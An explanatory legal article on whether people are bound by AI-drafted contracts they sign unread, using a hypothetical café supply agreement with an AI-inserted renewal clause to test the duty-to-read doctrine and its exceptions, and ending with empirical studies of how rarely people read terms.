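# Signing AI-drafted contracts unread and the legal duty to read

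## Agreements, documents and signatures, and where AI enters

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Two people can make one by talking, but when a lot of money is at stake they usually write the terms down and sign the document. In common-law countries, whose contract law grew out of English court decisions, a signature generally binds the signer to every term in the document, even those the signer hasn't read. Lawyers call this rule the duty to read. The rule developed when a person wrote the terms, even if that person was a lawyer neither party had met. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now turn a few lines of instruction into a complete agreement, so a business can owe money under a clause that no human on either side wrote or read.

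### The agreement and the document

The law distinguishes a deal from the document that records it, though people often call the document "the contract." The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted for sales of goods and other commercial dealings, also distinguishes the deal from its legal effect. In Massachusetts's version of the Code, the General Court's *Section 1-201* defines the two without mentioning a document. "Agreement" means the bargain that the parties in fact made, which a court finds in their language or infers from circumstances such as their earlier dealings. "Contract" means the total legal obligation that results from that bargain under the Code and any other applicable law.

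A document is evidence of the deal. Murray's *The Parol Evidence Process and Standardized Agreements*, a 1975 article on how American law treats written agreements, counts this among the basic principles of contract law. The document may leave out terms, and a court then fills the gaps with, for example, a reasonable price or a reasonable time for performance. It may also include terms that nobody discussed. Mik (2026), in *Contractual Deepfakes*, points out that some documents have no deal behind them, such as a blank template or the last draft of a negotiation that collapsed. Such a document does not bind the parties until they sign it or adopt it in some other way. An AI system that returns twelve pages of clauses has therefore written a document but has not formed a contract.

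Signing a document gives it much more weight. Once the parties adopt a writing as the final and complete record of their deal, Murray explains, it discharges their earlier agreements on the matters it covers. A supplier's earlier spoken assurance that "you can stop whenever you like" may then count for nothing against a clause that sets a fixed term. Fraud, duress, mistake and unconscionability (gross unfairness resulting from an unfair process) remain defences. A court can also correct an error made in writing up the document, a remedy that English lawyers call rectification and American lawyers call reformation. The party challenging the document has the burden of proof.

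All this rests on the objective theory of contract, the view that courts should judge agreement by how a reasonable person would understand the parties' words and actions, not by their private thoughts. Mik observes that people often sign documents that they have not read and that do not represent what they agreed, yet the law still assumes that the document is the agreement. A signed text binds the parties whether a lawyer typed it or a model generated it, and Mik finds nothing in existing case law to suggest a separate rule for generated text. This concession is more persuasive because Mik is a severe critic of AI drafting.

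### What a signature or a click does

Most contracts need no signature. *Electronic Execution of Documents*, a 2019 report by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that most agreements there can be made orally or by conduct. Exceptions include guarantees and sales of land. American law is stricter about goods. According to LawShelf, a legal education site, a contract for goods worth $500 or more needs a written record signed by the party it would be enforced against, though the record need not be complete or even accurate. England abolished its own writing requirement for goods in 1954.

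Where people do sign a document, the signature mainly shows that they intend to be bound by it. It may also confirm that they have notice of the contents. The Law Commission's test is objective and turns on whether the signer's conduct would indicate that intention to a reasonable person. The form of the mark hardly matters. The Law Commission's project page, *Electronic execution of documents*, lists signatures that courts have accepted, including an X, initials, the words "Your loving mother", a name typed at the bottom of an email and a click on an "I accept" box.

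American federal law is much the same. The U.S. Code defines an electronic signature as an electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to or logically associates with a record and adopts with the intent to sign. The law firm DLA Piper (2019) notes that typed names and click-throughs meet this definition. Lawyers use "assent" for any outward act by which a party agrees to be bound. None of these definitions requires the signer to read the document, so a person who clicks to accept a contract without reading it has still signed it.

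The Law Commission groups legislators' reasons for requiring signatures on some documents into three kinds. A signed writing provides evidence of the deal and its terms, labels the document so that outsiders can tell what it is, and cautions the signer, who should not enter a transaction without realizing it. An unread click serves the first two purposes tolerably well but does much less to caution the signer. Selwood Research, which responded to the Commission's consultation, complained that lenders conclude consumer credit agreements with a click of the debtor's mouse that has "very little cautionary effect".

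### Contracts on pre-written terms

Much of what people sign is a standard-form contract, in which one side offers the same pre-written terms to many others, who usually must accept them all or go elsewhere. Phone plans, software licences, car rentals and many supply agreements between businesses work this way. McCoy (2025) reports in *Inflection Points in the Drafting of the Restatement* that American courts commonly enforce such terms against consumers who have shown assent and had reasonable notice of them.

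Some business owners also accept other parties' contracts without changes. *1 in 4 SMBs sign contracts as is* (Mine) describes a spring 2026 survey of 1,102 American adults for the online legal service Rocket Lawyer, in which nearly a quarter of the business owners said they sign contracts exactly as presented. A person can read a contract closely and then sign it unchanged, so the figure measures a lack of bargaining and is weak evidence about reading. Rocket Lawyer sells contract documents, so it has an interest in the subject.

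People also drafted legal documents without a lawyer before AI. *The New Era of Lawyerless Contracting* (Nenadic, 2026) traces the practice from the templates of trade and consumer organizations to online generators, which assemble a document from pre-defined clauses. Research by Nenadic and colleagues found that generators produced 18% of the privacy policies on Swiss websites. Large platforms also set terms, and close to a million apps use Apple's default licence. Users of templates, generators and platform defaults may never read the clauses, but somebody wrote them in advance and could in principle explain why they are there.

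### What AI drafting tools do

In *Generative Contracts*, Williams imagines that Alice wants to sell her car to Bob. They have agreed on a price, and neither is a lawyer. Until recently, they could shake hands, write their own contract, fill in a form, or pay a lawyer hundreds of dollars. Now they can also ask a generative AI model to write the contract.

Alice describes the deal in ordinary language, the model returns a full document, and she signs it, edits it or sends it to Bob. The model composes the text from patterns it learned in training and from whatever she typed or attached. Her description may cover only the car, the price and the delivery date. If she gave no instructions about liability, disputes or termination, the model either writes those clauses itself or leaves them out.

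Individuals and small businesses increasingly use general chatbots to generate contracts, according to Nenadic. Firms such as Harvey and Legora sell drafting tools to lawyers. The two markets are less separate than they look, because legal AI vendors typically build on the same general models, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) explains.

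Much of the professional software is designed for someone to check the result. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic Targets Lawyers With Claude For Word* (2026) describes a tool that drafts from a template inside Microsoft Word and can show every edit as a tracked change for the user to review before accepting. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) also describes comparing each clause with a team's playbook, the written positions a company wants its contracts to follow. Unlike a company with a playbook, a shopkeeper who types three sentences into a chatbot usually hasn't decided beforehand what to accept on, say, renewal.

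It is hard to say how many people use AI to draft contracts. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) finds that lawyers or staff at many law firms already use AI for a first draft. Precise figures are suspect. The National Law Review traced the popular claim that 97% of lawyers use AI to a survey of 72 people. Even less is known about how laypeople use AI for drafting, and Nenadic calls the evidence scarce.

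In the best-known story, Robert Levine sold his Florida home for $954,800 with ChatGPT's help on pricing, marketing and negotiation. Angelo (2026) reports in *A man let ChatGPT sell his home* that Levine also hired a lawyer, who according to Nenadic reviewed the contract. Selling a house justifies a lawyer's fee, but buying a year's supply of coffee may not.

### The café contract

Suppose a café owner and a local roaster agree that the roaster will supply coffee for $2,000 a month for one year, or $24,000 in all. The owner asks an AI to draft a supply agreement on those terms. The draft is 6,000 words long, and one clause renews the agreement for another 24 months unless a party gives notice 90 days before the year ends. Both sides sign it without reading it.

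If the year ends on 31 December, the last day for notice is 2 October. An owner who misses that date has, under the document as written, committed the café to another $48,000 of coffee, twice the value of the deal the two of them discussed. In England their handshake would have made a contract for the first year. In the United States the deal is well above the $500 threshold, so the signed document also makes the bargain enforceable, and it adds the renewal clause.

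Businesses can lose track of discounts, credits and renewals in the supplier agreements they have signed. PYMNTS's *Docusign’s AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings* (2026) describes a product from the electronic-signature company Docusign that reads signed agreements and flags these terms.

The same clause can get into a contract in different ways. In variant 1, the signer's own AI drafted the agreement, as in the story above. In variant 2, the roaster's AI drafted it and the roaster sent it to the café. In variant 3, the owner and the roaster each instructed an AI agent, a program that can take steps on a person's behalf, and the two agents settled the terms without any human seeing the text.

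Variant 2 is close to an ordinary standard form contract. The owner signs terms supplied by the roaster, and it hardly matters to the owner whether those terms came from a law firm, a trade association or a chatbot. But the roaster may be less familiar with the terms than it would be with a standard form. A business that uses one form for years has many chances to learn what is in it, whereas one that generates a new text for each customer may know its own terms no better than the customer does.

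Variant 1 is stranger because the side that supplies a form usually gains from the wording, but here the owner supplied a clause that works against the owner. The roaster stands to gain $48,000 in sales from a term it never requested and does not know about. Neither side tricked the other or pressed for anything.

Variant 3 resembles some older systems. The Law Commission's report mentions stock re-ordering systems in which software acts, without human intervention, on messages between large retailers and their suppliers. The U.S. Code calls such a program an "electronic agent", a term that covers software a person uses to initiate an action or respond to records without an individual's review at the time. A re-ordering system mostly repeats purchases on terms that people settled beforehand, though, while the café's agent helps to settle the terms. Nenadic still treats agents that negotiate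 as a possible future development, but some of the tools involved are already on sale. Docusign (2026) announced in September that it would open its server to every AI agent at the end of that month, and Anthropic's connection to Docusign covers the workflow from drafting through signature.

In all three variants the owner chose to buy coffee for a year at $2,000 a month. The owner did not choose 24 months or 90 days, at least not in the sense of having those numbers in mind. One could say that the AI is the effective author of the renewal clause, since it settled what the clause says, and that the signature was a formality. One could also say that the owner knew some pages were unread, signed anyway, and so made a decision about them. This leaves open what the owner decided by signing.

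## The duty to read and its exceptions

If the café owner refused to pay for the extra 24 months and the roaster sued, the duty to read would favour the roaster. The owner would need an exception, and most exceptions depend on something the other side did or knew. Those are harder to invoke when the owner's own software wrote the clause.

### A bar on pleading ignorance

Some American judges say that a signer has a duty to read the contract. Others say that the law conclusively presumes that the signer knew its contents and agreed to them. Knapp (2015), in *Is There a “Duty to Read”?*, thinks both ways of stating the rule are misleading.

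A legal duty normally gives someone else a remedy when it is breached, but nobody can sue the owner for not reading. Before signing, the owner owes the roaster nothing, and the only breach that can follow is a later failure to buy coffee. Knapp compares the rule to the "duty" to mitigate losses. The victim of a breach who lets losses pile up hasn't wronged anyone, but cannot recover the losses that a reasonable effort would have avoided. In the same way, people who sign without reading cannot defeat a claim by saying they didn't know the clause was there.

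A conclusive presumption is a fact that the law treats as true even when someone could prove it false. Courts do sometimes release people who signed unread, so Knapp prefers the term "presumption of knowing assent", which the signer can rebut in some situations. Despite all the exceptions, Knapp thinks someone who knowingly and voluntarily assents to a written contract must still keep to its terms unless there is fraud, mistake or another excuse. An Ontario judgment in Alexi's *Is a party bound to the terms of a contract* includes the condition that the signer knows the document affects their legal rights, as the café owner did.

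The leading English case is *L'Estrange v F Graucob Limited* (1934). Mrs L'Estrange, who ran a café in Llandudno, agreed to buy a cigarette machine from two salesmen who called on her. She signed a paper headed "Sales Agreement" without reading it, believing it was an order form. A clause in small print excluded every express or implied condition, statement or warranty. The machine did not work properly, and she sued on the warranty of fitness for purpose that the law ordinarily implies into a sale.

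She lost, even though the print was so small that the clause was hard to read. Lord Justice Scrutton held that, without fraud or misrepresentation, a signed contractual document binds the signer and "it is wholly immaterial whether he has read the document or not".

American courts apply the duty to read even to some documents that nobody signs. Timothy Murray's *Drafting Blunder* (2018) recounts a 1923 New York case against the Cunard steamship company, whose ticket stated in large print that the passenger accepted it on the terms that followed. Judge Benjamin Cardozo thought that even the most casual observer would see that the ticket was a contract, and wrote that "the passenger who omits to read takes the risk of the omission".

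### Why courts keep the rule

According to the argument from reliance, a person who signs a paper they know to be a contract shows the other side that they accept its terms. The other side can't tell whether the signer read them, and reasonably begins to perform, for example by ordering green coffee beans. Letting the signer back out after that would be unjust, so the law stops the signer from denying the agreement.

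Knapp objects that this assumes the other side acted in good faith. A drafter who lied about the contents, or knew that the signer had misunderstood them, did not reasonably rely on the signature. If a court refuses to hear evidence of the lie because the drafter relied in good faith, it has assumed the point in dispute.

The café contract poses a different problem for the argument, because a roaster who has not read the renewal clause cannot have relied on it when signing. The roaster could still rely on it later. If the roaster discovers the clause on 3 October, the day after the owner's last chance to give notice, and then commits to two more years of beans, a court would have some reliance to protect.

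Certainty is the reason judges give most bluntly for the duty to read. In a Mississippi decision that Knapp quotes, the court feared that excusing non-readers "would absolutely destroy the value of all contracts". In *Lloyds Bank PLC v Waterhouse* (1993), the English court distinguished two worries. The first was the confusion that would follow if people could disown a document simply by saying they hadn't understood what they were signing. The second was that innocent third parties rely on signed documents, though the court noted that this did not arise on the facts. It doesn't arise in the café contract either, unless, for example, the roaster has sold its rights under the contract to someone else.

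The rule also avoids a problem of proof. People can easily claim afterwards that they never read a document, and it is hard to prove that they did. Knapp suggests that courts tacitly assume that most such claims are dishonest or attempts to force a settlement. A strict rule spares the honest party a trial, but it also means that some truthful signers lose. AI drafting may weaken this argument somewhat, because a saved chat can record what the owner asked for and what the program answered.

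Finally, people who bear the consequences of not reading have a reason to read. This works only if reading takes little effort compared with the risk and if people respond to the threat. At 240 words a minute, the café's 6,000-word draft takes 25 minutes to read, which is worth doing to avoid a $48,000 commitment. But courts have enforced the rule for generations and few people read standard terms, so it can't have much effect on behaviour. The incentive argument fits a one-off supply agreement better than the terms of a phone app.

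### Four meanings of "objective"

Clarke and Kapnoullas, in *When is a Signed Document Contractual?*, trace Scrutton's rule to freedom of contract and the objective theory. In the café dispute, the owner's signature means what a reasonable roaster would have taken it to mean, so the owner's private belief that the deal ended in December does not count by itself.

In *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, Cohen (2026) argues that courts use four objective theories, each with its own idea of who is at fault.

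| Version | How a court finds the parties' intent | Whose fault matters |
|---|---|---|
| Objective as manifested | From words and conduct directed at the other party, as that party reasonably understood them | A party whose conduct misled the other, weighed against how the other responded |
| Objective as written | From the document, as the best evidence | The party who failed to put its interests in writing or to read the other party's writing |
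| Objective as evidentiary | From all the evidence except the parties' own testimony | A party who took opportunistic advantage |
| Objective as average | From an outside standard, such as the usage of a trade | A party who claims afterwards to be unusual, or who failed to learn the standard or contract out of it |

The duty to read is part of the written version, under which the café's renewal clause is binding. The other versions are less favourable to the roaster. The two parties' emails and the owner's chat with the AI may all refer to a single year, which would matter under the evidentiary version. Cohen finds that version mainly in defences such as mistake and misrepresentation. Under the average version, a court would ask how coffee supply contracts usually renew.

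Variant 1, in which the owner's AI drafted the agreement, fits the written version badly because the fault Cohen describes is failing to read the other party's writing. Here the writing came from the owner's side, and the roaster did not read it either.

### Fraud and misrepresentation

A signer can escape a term if the other party misdescribed it, an exception Scrutton allowed for in *L'Estrange*. An innocent misdescription is enough. In the English judgment reproduced by Trans-Lex, a customer left a dress with a cleaner, and the shop assistant told her that the paper she was signing excluded liability for certain risks, such as damage to beads and sequins. It actually excluded liability for any damage, however caused. The judge treated the assistant's statement as a misrepresentation, "though a perfectly innocent one", and the cleaner could not rely on the wider exclusion.

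*Not My Doctrine?* (Connell, 2016) shows, in a table of contract defences, that misrepresentation requires a false statement made by or on behalf of the party trying to enforce the contract.

In the Supreme Court of Mississippi's *Godfrey v. Huntington Lumber & Supply Company* (1991), the statement came from someone else. A contractor named Huntington was preparing a bid to renovate part of a school. The specifications told bidders to include $9,000 for contingencies, which the school board would keep if it wasn't needed. Huntington telephoned the architect, a friend, who assured him that an addendum had removed the $9,000. The architect believed this, but his junior colleague had forgotten to make the change. Huntington bid $77,700 without reading the addendum, won, and later signed the contract. The board paid him $68,700, which was $9,000 less than his bid.

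The court accepted that a person must generally read a contract before signing it, but held that Huntington's negligence was minor compared with that of the architects, who had written the addendum and hadn't checked it either. The architects paid the $9,000, while the board, which had not misdescribed anything, kept the contract price as written.

Other American courts are less forgiving. Knapp reports that judges routinely reject fraud claims because nobody can reasonably rely on a spoken statement that the document in front of them contradicts.

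In variant 2, where the roaster's AI drafted the agreement, the exception could help the owner. Suppose the roaster sends the contract with an AI-written cover note describing it as "a one-year supply agreement, no ongoing commitment". The roaster has sent that statement as its own, so the exception can apply even though the roaster believed it. If the roaster sent no description, its silence about a clause that anyone could read would not normally be enough to trigger the exception. In variant 1, the exception fails because the roaster has described nothing.

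### Mistake

A person is mistaken about a contract term only if they hold a false belief about it, such as believing that the contract ends in December when it actually renews. Someone who has never thought about renewal is ignorant of the term rather than mistaken about it.

If both parties hold the same mistaken belief about what the document contains, a court may correct it. If only one party is mistaken, the law is much stricter. According to Connell's table, the usual common-law question is whether the other party actually knew of the mistake. *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939) is a standard English example. Sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when the parties had been negotiating per piece, which made the price far too low. The buyer must have realized the mistake, and the court would not let the buyer enforce the offer.

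American courts often consult the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 157, which the Supreme Court of Mississippi quotes in full, careless reading does not always bar relief. A mistaken party who should have discovered the facts can still get relief, unless that party acted in bad faith or fell below reasonable standards of fair dealing.

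Section 157 only removes an obstacle to relief, though. The signer must still satisfy the Restatement's other rules on mistake. Under section 154, people bear the risk of a mistake if they knew their knowledge was limited but treated it as sufficient. An owner who knowingly skipped most of a 6,000-word draft comes close to that description.

In both variants the owner's prospects depend on whether the roaster noticed the owner's mistake. A roaster who never read the clause cannot have known that the owner was mistaken about it. But if the roaster read it, realized that the owner thought the deal was for one year, and kept quiet, the roaster is in a much weaker position, even if the owner's AI wrote the clause.

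### *Non est factum*

A successful plea of *non est factum* ("it is not my deed") makes a signed document void. Mason (2014), in *The Narrow Doctrine of Non Est Factum Under English Common Law*, traces the plea to a sixteenth-century case about an illiterate person who signed a deed that someone had read out incorrectly. The modern test has three parts. The signer must have been unable, through no fault of their own, to understand the document, or someone must have tricked them. The document must differ in substance or kind from what the signer intended to sign. The signer must also prove that they took reasonable care.

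In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), an elderly woman meant to give her house to her nephew so that he could borrow against it, on condition that she could keep living there. Her glasses were broken, so she signed a document unread after the nephew's friend told her it was a deed of gift to the nephew. It instead transferred the house to the friend, who mortgaged it and defaulted. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the document bound her. She had intended to transfer her house and had done so, though to a different person, and she could have checked the name.

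The plea occasionally succeeds. In an 1897 case that Mason describes, a man asked an acquaintance to witness some confidential deeds, which he covered with paper, leaving holes for the signatures. The documents were promissory notes in the man's favour, and the court released the acquaintance from them. Estates Gazette's *Trustees of Beardsley Theobalds Retirement Benefit Scheme v Yardley* reports a more recent case in which the plea succeeded, where a man signed a guarantee in the reasonable belief that he was only witnessing other people's signatures.

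The café owner would lose in both variants. A supply agreement with a long renewal is still a supply agreement, and Lord Reid also said in *Saunders* that the plea is not open to anyone "content to sign without taking the trouble to try to find out" the document's general effect.

### Hidden terms and hurried signatures

The duty to read applies to documents that look like contracts, so an unread term on page 40 of a signed loan agreement can bind the signer. Timothy Murray's examples of papers that don't look like contracts include dry-cleaning tickets, parking stubs, and the brochure in a smartphone's box. A customer takes a dry-cleaning ticket to get a coat back, and courts often hold that a limit on liability printed on the back does not bind the customer unless the business drew attention to it.

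The same reasoning governs many websites. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send a customer's claim to private arbitration. Devin Rose had opened a free account with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and later paid $30 for a month's subscription, which he says renewed without clear warning. For the terms to bind him, the site had to give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and he had to do something that unambiguously showed assent. The link to the terms was at the bottom of the screen, below the sign-up buttons, and users did not have to tick a box. Adopting the reasoning of an August ruling on an identical xAI screen, the judge held that Rose lacked adequate notice and so had not agreed to arbitrate. She did not decide whether the renewals were lawful.

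This exception doesn't help an owner who signed a document headed "Supply Agreement". It might have helped if the roaster's system had emailed a "confirm your order" button with a faint link to the 6,000-word agreement.

Courts disagree about whether a business must ever point out a harsh term in a document that the customer signs. In *Tilden Rent-A-Car v Clendenning* (1978), Clendenning rented a car at Vancouver airport, paid extra for full collision cover, and signed the form in front of the clerk without reading it. A clause on the back removed the cover if the driver had drunk any alcohol. He crashed after drinking, and the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause because the transaction was hurried and informal, the company knew that he hadn't read the form, and it had taken no reasonable steps to alert him to a term so at odds with what he thought he was buying.

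The High Court of Australia took the stricter view in *Toll v Alphapharm* (2004), a dispute over vaccines damaged in transport and storage. A manager had signed a credit application without reading the conditions on the back, despite a request near the signature line to do so. The conditions excluded the carrier's liability. The court reaffirmed *L'Estrange* and held that when someone has signed a contract, courts need not ask whether the signer had sufficient notice of particular terms.

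*Toll* gives more weight to what outsiders may assume from a signature, while *Tilden* gives more to what the business knew about the signer. In variant 2, an owner in Ontario could argue that the roaster knew nobody would study 6,000 words for a coffee order, though the owner had days to read the document and Clendenning had minutes at a counter. An owner in Australia could not use that argument. In variant 1, *Tilden* would help the owner little even in Ontario, because the owner gave the roaster the document.

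### Terms the signer would have refused

Section 211(3) of the Restatement comes closest to the test an aggrieved signer would want a court to apply. Under it, a term in a standardized agreement is not part of the contract if the other party had reason to believe that the signer would not have agreed knowing the term was there. A court may infer that the other party had such reason if the term is bizarre or oppressive, or if it defeats the main purpose of the deal.

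Arizona's highest court relied on section 211 in *Darner Motor Sales v. Universal Underwriters* (1984). A car dealer had not read an insurance policy that covered less than the insurer's agent had led him to expect, and the court allowed his claim to proceed. Knapp finds that the related doctrine of "reasonable expectations" is largely confined to insurance, where nobody expects customers to understand their policies.

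The café owner in variant 2 has a respectable argument under section 211(3), because a small café might well refuse a renewal twice as long as the original deal, with a deadline three months before the year ends. The difficulty is that a roaster that generated the text that morning and did not read it may say it had no reason to believe anything about clause 31. A court would probably give that reply little weight, since accepting it would reward suppliers for not reading their own contracts.

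In variant 1, the owner would be asking a court to strike a term from the owner's own draft because the roaster should have realized that the owner would reject it. That is not impossible if the roaster read the clause, but it reverses the section's purpose.

Members of the American Law Institute also approved the text of a Restatement of Consumer Contracts in 2022. It accepts that consumers do not read standard terms. These terms still become part of the contract if the consumer had reasonable notice of them and a reasonable opportunity to review them. Courts then protect consumers mainly by refusing to enforce unconscionable terms and by acting against deception. This Restatement does not cover the café contract because the owner is buying for a business.

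### Unconscionability and unfair-terms statutes

American courts can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms. According to Knapp, a party who succeeds with such a claim nearly always shows that the term is extremely unfair, and usually also shows some defect in how the other party obtained consent. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a shop sold furniture on instalments under a form that kept a balance owing on every item until the customer had paid for all of them. A customer who defaulted on a stereo could therefore lose everything she had bought there over several years. The federal appeals court in Washington held that judges could refuse to enforce such a term, and sent the case back for a hearing on the facts.

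The café's clause is far milder than that, because the owner would receive coffee every month at a price both sides had thought fair. In variant 1 the roaster did nothing unfair. In variant 2 the owner could point to the length of the document, though length alone rarely proves an unfair process. Mason notes that England has not formally adopted a general doctrine of this kind and that its courts prefer narrower ones such as undue influence.

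Legislatures have gone further. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights, to the consumer's detriment. The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes automatic renewals with an unreasonably early deadline for opting out. The café's clause might well fit that description, but this rule would not protect the café because it is not a consumer.

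For contracts between businesses, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 mainly controls clauses that exclude or limit liability. Today Mrs L'Estrange could argue under it that the exclusion was unreasonable. The Act mostly does not apply to renewal clauses. Australia's unfair-terms law also protects small businesses that sign standard-form contracts, so a café there could challenge the clause in variant 2. The café would have difficulty in variant 1, because the law targets forms the other side prepared.

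These statutes apply whether or not the signer read the term. They reduce the importance of the duty to read by giving more weight to what the contract says.

### Signing in blank

People signed documents for others to complete long before AI. In *United Dominions Trust v Western* (1975), a car buyer signed a finance company's form in blank and left the dealer to fill in the figures. The dealer entered figures the buyer had not agreed to, and the finance company relied on the form when it advanced the money. The English Court of Appeal held that the buyer was bound by the completed form.

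Mason quotes Lord Justice Bridge, who could see "no conceivable basis" for distinguishing someone who signs a complete document unread from someone who trusts a scribe to complete one afterwards. Mason thinks people who sign a blank document are normally responsible for whatever someone later writes into it, even if the added terms are fraudulent or wrong. The defence of *non est factum* is available in theory if the added terms make the transaction essentially different and the signer was not careless, but it is hard to show that signing a blank form was careful.

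Lord Justice Buckley, an English judge, explained why a signer's ignorance of the terms need not matter, in a passage the Court of Appeal (Hong Kong) later quoted in *Banque Nationale De Paris v Chan U Tong* (1967). He imagined a client whose solicitor brings him a document and says "this is your lease". The client signs without asking about the rent or the covenants. Buckley considered the client bound because he was content to make the document his own whatever it contained.

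The owner who signs an AI's draft resembles both the car buyer and the solicitor's client. The owner's case is weaker than the buyer's in one respect, because the café's text was complete before anyone signed it. It is stronger in another, because the finance company knew the deal only from the form, whereas the roaster took part in the conversation about one year's coffee and knows what was said as well as the owner does. Bridge's reasoning covers the owner's carelessness, but in this case there is no innocent lender to protect.

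How far a signature on a blank document binds the signer also depends on the authority the signer gave. The House of Lords said in *London Joint Stock Bank Ltd v MacMillan and Arthur* that a bank's customer who signs a blank cheque and leaves an agent to complete it is liable on the cheque as the agent fills it in. Under traditional bills-of-exchange legislation, a bill made from a signed blank binds those who signed before its completion only if the person who completed it kept strictly to the authority given.

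Trusting someone with one's business affairs in general can give them the authority to sign. The chef Gordon Ramsay argued that his guarantee of a London lease did not bind him because a manager had applied his signature with a machine. Penningtons' *A case to digest* reports that the judge listed 42 legal documents signed with the machine. It was not proven that Ramsay knew of this guarantee, but he had given the manager extensive, if not total, trust in business matters, and the court held him to the guarantee.

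If the owner had signed a blank last page and told an AI to write the agreement that would precede it, a court would have to decide whether an instruction to write up "one year at $2,000 a month" authorized a two-year renewal. In variant 1, the owner signed after the AI had finished, so the signature applies to the finished text and the roaster does not have to prove what the owner told the software.

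Motor Finance Online describes a 2014 English appeal by two solicitors who had signed a blank hire agreement for office equipment after a salesman told them it was only for a credit check. They were not bound by the agreement because they had told the salesman they were refusing the equipment before the finance company accepted their offer. Having signed a blank form would not have been enough to release them.

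English law is also stricter about deeds, the formal documents required for transfers of land and some other transactions. Walker Morris' *Execution of deeds by physically absent signatories* (2020) explains that parties cannot attach a signature page to a deed that someone has altered since they signed, though the position differs for ordinary contracts. CMS's *How unilateral amendments to a deed may cost a lender its security* (2026) discusses a case in which a change made after signing, without the other party's approval, made a lender's charge over property void. The change had to be deliberate and material to have this effect, but the lender's good faith did not save the charge. It is unclear whether an edit that a program makes without being instructed to would count as deliberate.

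### When the signer's own AI misdescribes the draft

Suppose that in variant 1 the owner had asked the AI, "Does this tie me in after December?" and it had wrongly answered no. The owner would have made some effort to find out, but could not plead misrepresentation against the roaster, because neither the roaster nor anyone acting on its behalf gave the false answer. The owner also could not plead mistake unless the roaster knew of the error. The law would treat the owner much as it would treat someone whose bookkeeper had misread the contract.

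*Non est factum* is the one doctrine that does not require the other party to have done anything wrong. Connell points out that it depends only on the signer and the "explainer", whoever gave the signer a fundamentally incorrect account of the document. An AI could perhaps be the explainer. A blind café owner whose phone reads out a personal guarantee as a delivery receipt is in nearly the same position as the illiterate signer for whom judges first widened the plea. For the sighted owner of variant 1, the plea fails for the reasons given in *Saunders*. Canadian law is no more lenient. Alexi's *What are the reasons for judgment in cases involving careless signing?* quotes an Alberta judgment in which carelessness apparently rules out the plea even where someone had totally misrepresented the contents.

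The owner might instead pursue the company that provides the AI. *Godfrey* is a possible model, because the architects who misinformed the contractor paid him and the school board kept its contract. But the architects were professionals whom the contractor knew and had telephoned about this very point. A chatbot's provider usually warns that answers may be wrong and limits its liability in standard terms that the owner has probably not read. *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026), an article on AI's failings in drafting and negotiation, treats responsibility for harm from an AI-drafted contract as an open question.

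Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports one such claim, filed in California on 7 July 2026 by the owner of a bridal design business. She alleges that the confidentiality agreements she generated for manufacturers with a paid ChatGPT subscription were incomplete. She is suing the provider, so the court need not decide whether an unread AI draft binds the person who signs it. No reported decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decided that point, and for now a court would have to reason from cases involving vending machines, blank forms and broken glasses.

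## Whether people read and understand what they sign

The café owner might never open the agreement, might give up before reaching the renewal clause (clause 31), or might read the clause and misunderstand it. Legal scholars call the failure to open or read terms the no-reading problem. Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026), in *Read But Not Understood?*, add a "no-understanding problem", which they think is harder for contract law to accept. People who don't try to read have at least made a choice, often a sensible one, so it is coherent to hold them to the terms. It is much stranger to say that people agreed to a text they would have misunderstood even after studying it.

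### Opening the terms

The best evidence on whether people open terms comes from records of what they did online. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked people shopping for software. The version published in 2014 covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement.

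The 2009 version covers 66 companies. It uses January 2007 logs from a panel of American households that had installed a program to record every web page they visited and the time they spent on it. Bakos and colleagues kept only companies whose customers could read the licence before buying but didn't have to. They counted a licence as opened if the page stayed up for at least one second, and they tried several definitions of a shopper, from anyone who viewed two pages to someone who had started to pay. Under every definition, fewer than 0.2% of shoppers for paid software opened the licence. Under the broadest definition, half of those who opened it left within 29 seconds, which is enough time to read about 150 words. The licences averaged 2,277 words.

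The logs cover one market in one month, long ago, and very few shoppers opened the licence terms (55 out of 120,545 visits to retailers, on the broadest definition). The researchers also checked whether shoppers learned about the terms elsewhere, and found almost nobody looking them up on 25 popular review and news sites.

Making terms easier to find does not seem to help much. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying a software licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Telling people that reading will be quick may work better. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019) reports six online experiments for the British government. In one of them, a "5 min read" label on a shop's privacy policy raised the share of people who opened it from about 16%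 to 33%. Two-thirds still did not open it, even though they knew they would be asked questions about the material and would earn roughly 10p for each correct answer.

### Reading what is on the screen

Some websites put the terms directly in front of the customer. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested what people do then by asking 543 people to sign up for NameDrop, a social network they had invented. The participants were undergraduates in a communications class, according to Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*. They believed that their university was working with a real company and that they were evaluating the site before its launch (WTOP, *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices*, 2016).

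Most of the students (74%) chose a quick sign-up that skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take an average adult about half an hour to read. All the students saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms let NameDrop share users' data with employers and the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment, but 98% of the students missed these clauses and 93% agreed to the terms.

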